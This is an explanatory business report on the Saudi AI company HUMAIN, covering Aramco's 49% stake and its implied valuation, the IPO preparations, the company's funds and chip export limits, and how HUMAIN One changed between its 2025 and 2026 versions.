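Vera Rubin is the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. Both Vera Rubin projects, which make up 70 of the 84 MW, still needed final agreements. In its announcement, HUMAIN gave no contract value or financing terms and didn't say whether the 84 MW counted toward the 500 MW it had announced with Nvidia in 2025. If it does, the plan covers about a sixth of that total. The Commerce Department set its export limit in terms of GB300s, and 21,000 of the chips are more powerful than those. HUMAIN might therefore need another export license, unless Washington has raised the limit since November 2025.

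The November 2026 loans to HUMAIN from Infra, the Saudi state infrastructure fund, are also more likely to pay for Nvidia or AMD chips than for Qualcomm's. Up to $293 million of the $667 million is for GPUs, enough for about 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs, while Qualcomm's AI200 is a different type of accelerator, though people in the industry sometimes use "GPU" loosely. The other $373 million is for substations and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW, about forty times as much as the GPUs would need.

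## Did Aramco buy its stake, and what came of the listing plan and HUMAIN One?

Aramco completed its purchase on November 1, 2026, a year after signing the term sheet, and now owns 49% of HUMAIN, while PIF kept 51%. In September 2026, HUMAIN began hiring a team to prepare its stock market listing, but it has announced no firm date or size for it. HUMAIN presented HUMAIN One as a launched product in October 2025, then as a new initiative with almost entirely different components in May 2026.

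### The term sheet

PIF and Aramco (2025) announced the non-binding term sheet in October 2025 and wrote that both "would contribute" AI assets, capabilities and talent to HUMAIN. They did not list the assets or give a price, closing date or percentage, so Aramco's "significant minority stake" could have meant 15% or 49%.

Several headlines made the sale sound more settled than it was. Arab News' *Aramco agrees to take minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain* (2025) at least called the term sheet non-binding in its first sentence. Varghese's *Aramco to acquire minority stake in PIF’s AI company HUMAIN* did the same under an equally definite headline. Arabian Business' *Saudi Aramco to acquire minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain* was probably the clearest, noting directly under the headline that the deal still depended on final contracts and regulatory approvals.

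Two days after the signing, Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) reported that Aramco had "acquired" the stake, but Aramco did not do so until a year later. In its quarterly results a week after the signing, Aramco (2025) still called the purchase "our plan to acquire" a stake.

### The closing

Aramco has acquired 49% of HUMAIN through a wholly owned subsidiary, leaving PIF with a majority, according to the closing announcement reprinted in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with "AI, compute, and digital assets". Both owners will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, according to *أرامكو تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من هيوماين بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية).

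The cash goes to HUMAIN, which can spend it on data centers and chips. The money would have gone to PIF if Aramco had bought existing shares from it. The announcement does not make clear how much Aramco had paid by the closing date, or whether it will contribute more after 2026.

The sum is small for Aramco, whose free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) was $28.2 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). HUMAIN wants 3 GW by 2030, which would cost about $30 billion before chips at MEED's estimate of $10 million per MW for the Al-Saad site. The sum would cover less than a tenth of that.

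### What the deal says about HUMAIN's value

Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) treats the cash as the price of the stake. On that reading, HUMAIN would be worth $2.6 billion divided by 0.49, or about $5.3 billion, including the new cash. But Aramco is also paying with assets, and neither owner has put a price on them. If those assets are worth A billion dollars, the implied value of HUMAIN in billions is:

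(2.6 + A) / 0.49

Each additional $1 billion of assets therefore raises the implied value by about $2 billion. HUMAIN would be worth about $7.3 billion with $1 billion of assets and about $15.5 billion with $5 billion. The $5.3 billion figure is best read as a rough minimum.

In the closing announcement, Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, said the company had achieved $11.3 billion in "Technology Realized Value" since 2023, much of it from AI. This is Aramco's own measure of what it has gained by using technology, and it covers more than AI. It doesn't show what the assets transferred to HUMAIN would sell for, so it can't be used to estimate the missing price.

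Even a complete valuation would not be a market price, because the Saudi state controls both shareholders. Private investors might value HUMAIN quite differently.

Aramco will also be a customer. It expects to use HUMAIN's infrastructure to put AI into its industrial operations, and to earn more from the AI and digital assets it already has. Its business could be valuable to HUMAIN, since few companies in the kingdom need as much computing. But the owners published no purchase volumes, and business from a 49% shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than business from a company with no stake.

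### The listing plan

At the October 2025 conference, Amin forecast that HUMAIN would list in three to four years, between late 2028 and late 2029. The first public sign of preparation came on September 5, 2026, when Amin wrote on LinkedIn that HUMAIN was hiring a small team for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, reported that Amin wanted people with top-tier consulting experience who had worked on IPO preparation. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين السعودية تبدأ في استقطاب فريق للتحضير للطرح العام* (2026) reported that their work would include testing HUMAIN's strategy and writing investor presentations, and noted that the post gave no new timetable or size for the offering. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) also reported that HUMAIN had not announced a definitive timetable or an offering size.

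Hiring a team is an early and inexpensive step toward a listing. The listing remains a stated aim, which HUMAIN can still postpone or drop with little loss.

PIF has its own reasons to want a listing. It has been short of cash and has pressed the companies it created to rely less on state funding, Martin reported. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would give HUMAIN permanent capital and audited accounts, which would also make its borrowing cheaper. The difficulty, in his view, is the timing. A company that lists in 2029 would meet public investors "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it". (Capex is spending on buildings and equipment.)

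This is a serious problem for a data center company, which pays for land, power and construction long before customers start paying rent. In 2029 HUMAIN would probably have large costs and only a few years of revenue. Investors would have to value it mainly on contracts and forecasts, and might demand a low share price to compensate for the risk. HUMAIN could wait to list until more sites earn money, but then it would have to fund the most expensive years of construction from other sources.

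Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates argued to Hancock that HUMAIN was also interested in outside investors because they would help it prepare for an arrangement with Washington like the one that lets G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, buy advanced American chips without individual licenses until 2027. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. Soliman's explanation is plausible, but the one large investor HUMAIN has brought in since then is another Saudi state-backed company, whose investment does not increase American ownership.

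The Aramco deal also complicates a listing. With 51%, PIF would lose its majority if HUMAIN issued new shares worth more than about 2% of the enlarged company and PIF bought none of them. To keep its majority, PIF would have to buy some of the new shares or have Aramco sell existing shares instead, in which case Aramco would receive the money rather than HUMAIN. PIF could also accept losing its majority, since it and Aramco would still control HUMAIN together.

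### Has a chip supplier invested?

Amin also hinted at the conference that one of HUMAIN's chip suppliers might invest in the company, EnterpriseAM reported. As of November 2026, no supplier appears to own shares in HUMAIN itself, since Aramco holds 49% and PIF holds the other 51%. A supplier could still invest in a joint venture, a single data center or one of HUMAIN's funds without showing up in those percentages, or buy HUMAIN shares before or during the listing.

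### The two funds

In September 2026 HUMAIN was also looking for global and local investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build data centers in the kingdom, Hancock wrote, citing Bloomberg. If most of the money comes from private investors, the fund would be a better test of private interest than the Aramco deal or the Infra loans, both of which came from the Saudi state. Developers usually borrow on top of such a fund, so it could pay for considerably more than $2.5 billion of construction.

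The $10 billion venture fund would buy stakes in AI companies around the world rather than pay directly for HUMAIN's data centers. HUMAIN first outlined the fund in 2025 and still had not launched it more than a year later. According to Hancock, Amin said it could start by the end of 2026 and might be larger than $10 billion. He also described a separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, for investing in AI companies in Saudi Arabia.

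Amin said HUMAIN would invest only in companies that agreed to run part of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the country, adding, "We don't do passive investments." The condition could help fill HUMAIN's data centers, but it would also make the company's sales harder to interpret. If HUMAIN invests $100 million in a startup that spends $20 million of it on HUMAIN's computing power, HUMAIN records $20 million in revenue that in effect came from its own money. Investors in a listing would want to see those sales separately.

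### HUMAIN One as launched in 2025

In its October 2025 launch release, HUMAIN described HUMAIN One as a layer that sits above a company's existing business software and gives staff a single place to make requests. It is not an operating system like Windows, which manages a computer's hardware.

An employee who wants a week off, for example, would type or speak the request. ALLaM, HUMAIN's Arabic-first language model, would help interpret it, and an "orchestration engine" would pass it to the software agent for leave requests. That agent would apply the company's policy, handle the approval and track the absence. Other personnel agents dealt with payroll, travel expenses and recruitment. In purchasing and finance, the release named an agent that prepares nondisclosure agreements and obtains government-certified digital signatures.

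HUMAIN offered companies the choice of connecting the agents to software they already had or moving their data into HUMAIN's own systems of record, the databases that hold a company's official personnel or financial information. Only the personnel system was live at launch. Moving payroll and accounts to a new supplier is slow and risky, so most large companies would probably have started with the first option.

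Saejong Lee, the head of HUMAIN One, demonstrated it live at the conference. This showed that a working version existed, but the demonstration was prepared, so it says little about how often the agents make mistakes in daily use. Their mistakes matter more than a chatbot's because an agent that misreads a request could pay the wrong amount or approve the wrong contract.

The three launch partners had very different roles:

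- Groq's contribution was the most concrete. HUMAIN stated that all the models behind HUMAIN One were already running on Groq's chips in Dammam.
- EY, the accounting and consulting firm, agreed to "explore" how its own AI tools for tax, accounting and personnel work could become HUMAIN One agents.
- Replit, whose software helps people write programs with AI, joined a campaign to make Saudi Arabia a "Nation of AI Coders". This was mainly about training and access, and had less to do with the office product.

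### The promised features

HUMAIN One launched without HUMAIN Connect, a video-calling tool due in late 2025, and HUMAIN Workhub, an office suite due in early 2026. Both dates had passed by May 2026, but HUMAIN's next major announcement about HUMAIN One mentioned neither tool. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the announcement was about tools for developers and HUMAIN may have released the office tools separately.

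The HUMAIN Marketplace, where outside developers were to publish and sell agents that run on HUMAIN One, had no launch date. The marketplace mentioned in the May announcement is Amazon's, where AWS customers buy software from many companies. Selling HUMAIN One there would help HUMAIN find customers, but it would not give outside developers the promised place to sell their own agents.

HUMAIN Chat, the company's consumer chatbot, is a separate product. Amin said at the conference that it had reached 300,000 active users in Saudi Arabia since its launch earlier that year and would expand to five new markets by the end of 2025, according to EnterpriseAM. That would be just under 1% of the kingdom's population, a respectable start for a new chatbot, though "active" could mean daily use or just one visit a month. Arab News still listed HUMAIN Chat among the company's products in September 2026.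 It is unclear whether the expansion happened on time.

### The 2026 version

On May 4, 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced that HUMAIN One, "powered by AWS", "will be" the industry's first operating system of its kind for building and governing AI agents. It called HUMAIN One "a new initiative" and did not mention the launch six months earlier. The two versions differ in most respects:

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
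|---|---|---|
| Status | "Launch", with personnel tools live | "New initiative", largely in the future tense |
| Main purpose | Carrying out office tasks | Building, running and governing AI agents |
| Components | Personnel and contract agents, Secretariat, Search, Connect, Workhub, Code | Code, Guardian, Eye, H2O Platform and SDK, Fabric |
| Computing | Groq's chips in Dammam | AWS data centers worldwide |
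| Intended reach | Companies using HUMAIN's software, plus a marketplace for agents | Organizations worldwide, through AWS Marketplace |

HUMAIN Code is the only component named in both versions. In October it was a tool that let staff create agents with little programming. By May it had become a broader workspace for developing AI products. Guardian tests those products, Eye looks for security problems, and Fabric manages the data they use. The H2O Platform and SDK is a toolkit for creating agents inside HUMAIN Code and coordinating their work.

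HUMAIN had therefore moved from selling finished office agents toward selling tools for companies to build their own. It did not explain the change. The office agents may still exist and now run on the new platform, in which case the May announcement covered a different part of the same product. But HUMAIN probably also changed its commercial strategy. A general toolkit is easier to sell abroad than personnel software, which has to follow each country's employment law. AWS also gave HUMAIN a sales channel it lacked in October.

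The new version was not fully available when HUMAIN announced it. HUMAIN wrote that the product "will also be available" on AWS Marketplace, and the AWS data centers in Saudi Arabia that were to support it had not yet opened.

The May announcement named no customers, and it is unclear whether any of the 2025 trials at government institutions and PIF companies became paid contracts. Aramco is an obvious candidate to be a customer now that it owns almost half of HUMAIN, but the closing announcement mentions only HUMAIN's AI infrastructure, services and solutions in general, not HUMAIN One.

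### HUMAIN OS

HUMAIN has since promised another operating system, this time for personal computers. At the end of August 2026 it launched the Horizon Ultra, a business laptop with a Qualcomm processor. The first version runs Microsoft Windows, and one due in 2027 will introduce HUMAIN OS, according to *Humain and Qualcomm launch the Horizon Ultra AI PC* (Salivio, 2026). Amin called HUMAIN OS "the next step" after working with Microsoft.

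The relationship between HUMAIN OS and HUMAIN One is confusing because HUMAIN's operating system and HUMAIN One appeared to be the same thing in October 2025. That month, HUMAIN described an earlier computer, the Horizon Pro, as "purpose-built to run HUMAIN's AI-native operating system", with a button that opened HUMAIN One. By September 2026, HUMAIN One ran on AWS as a platform for companies, while HUMAIN OS was a future product for individual machines.

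HUMAIN OS may replace Windows completely or run on top of it, as HUMAIN One did with existing business software. Running on top of Windows would be much easier, because a full replacement would need its own drivers and security updates, and businesses would hesitate to adopt it unless their existing programs still worked. If HUMAIN OS is the system HUMAIN had in mind for the Horizon Pro, buyers will have waited more than a year for it when it arrives.
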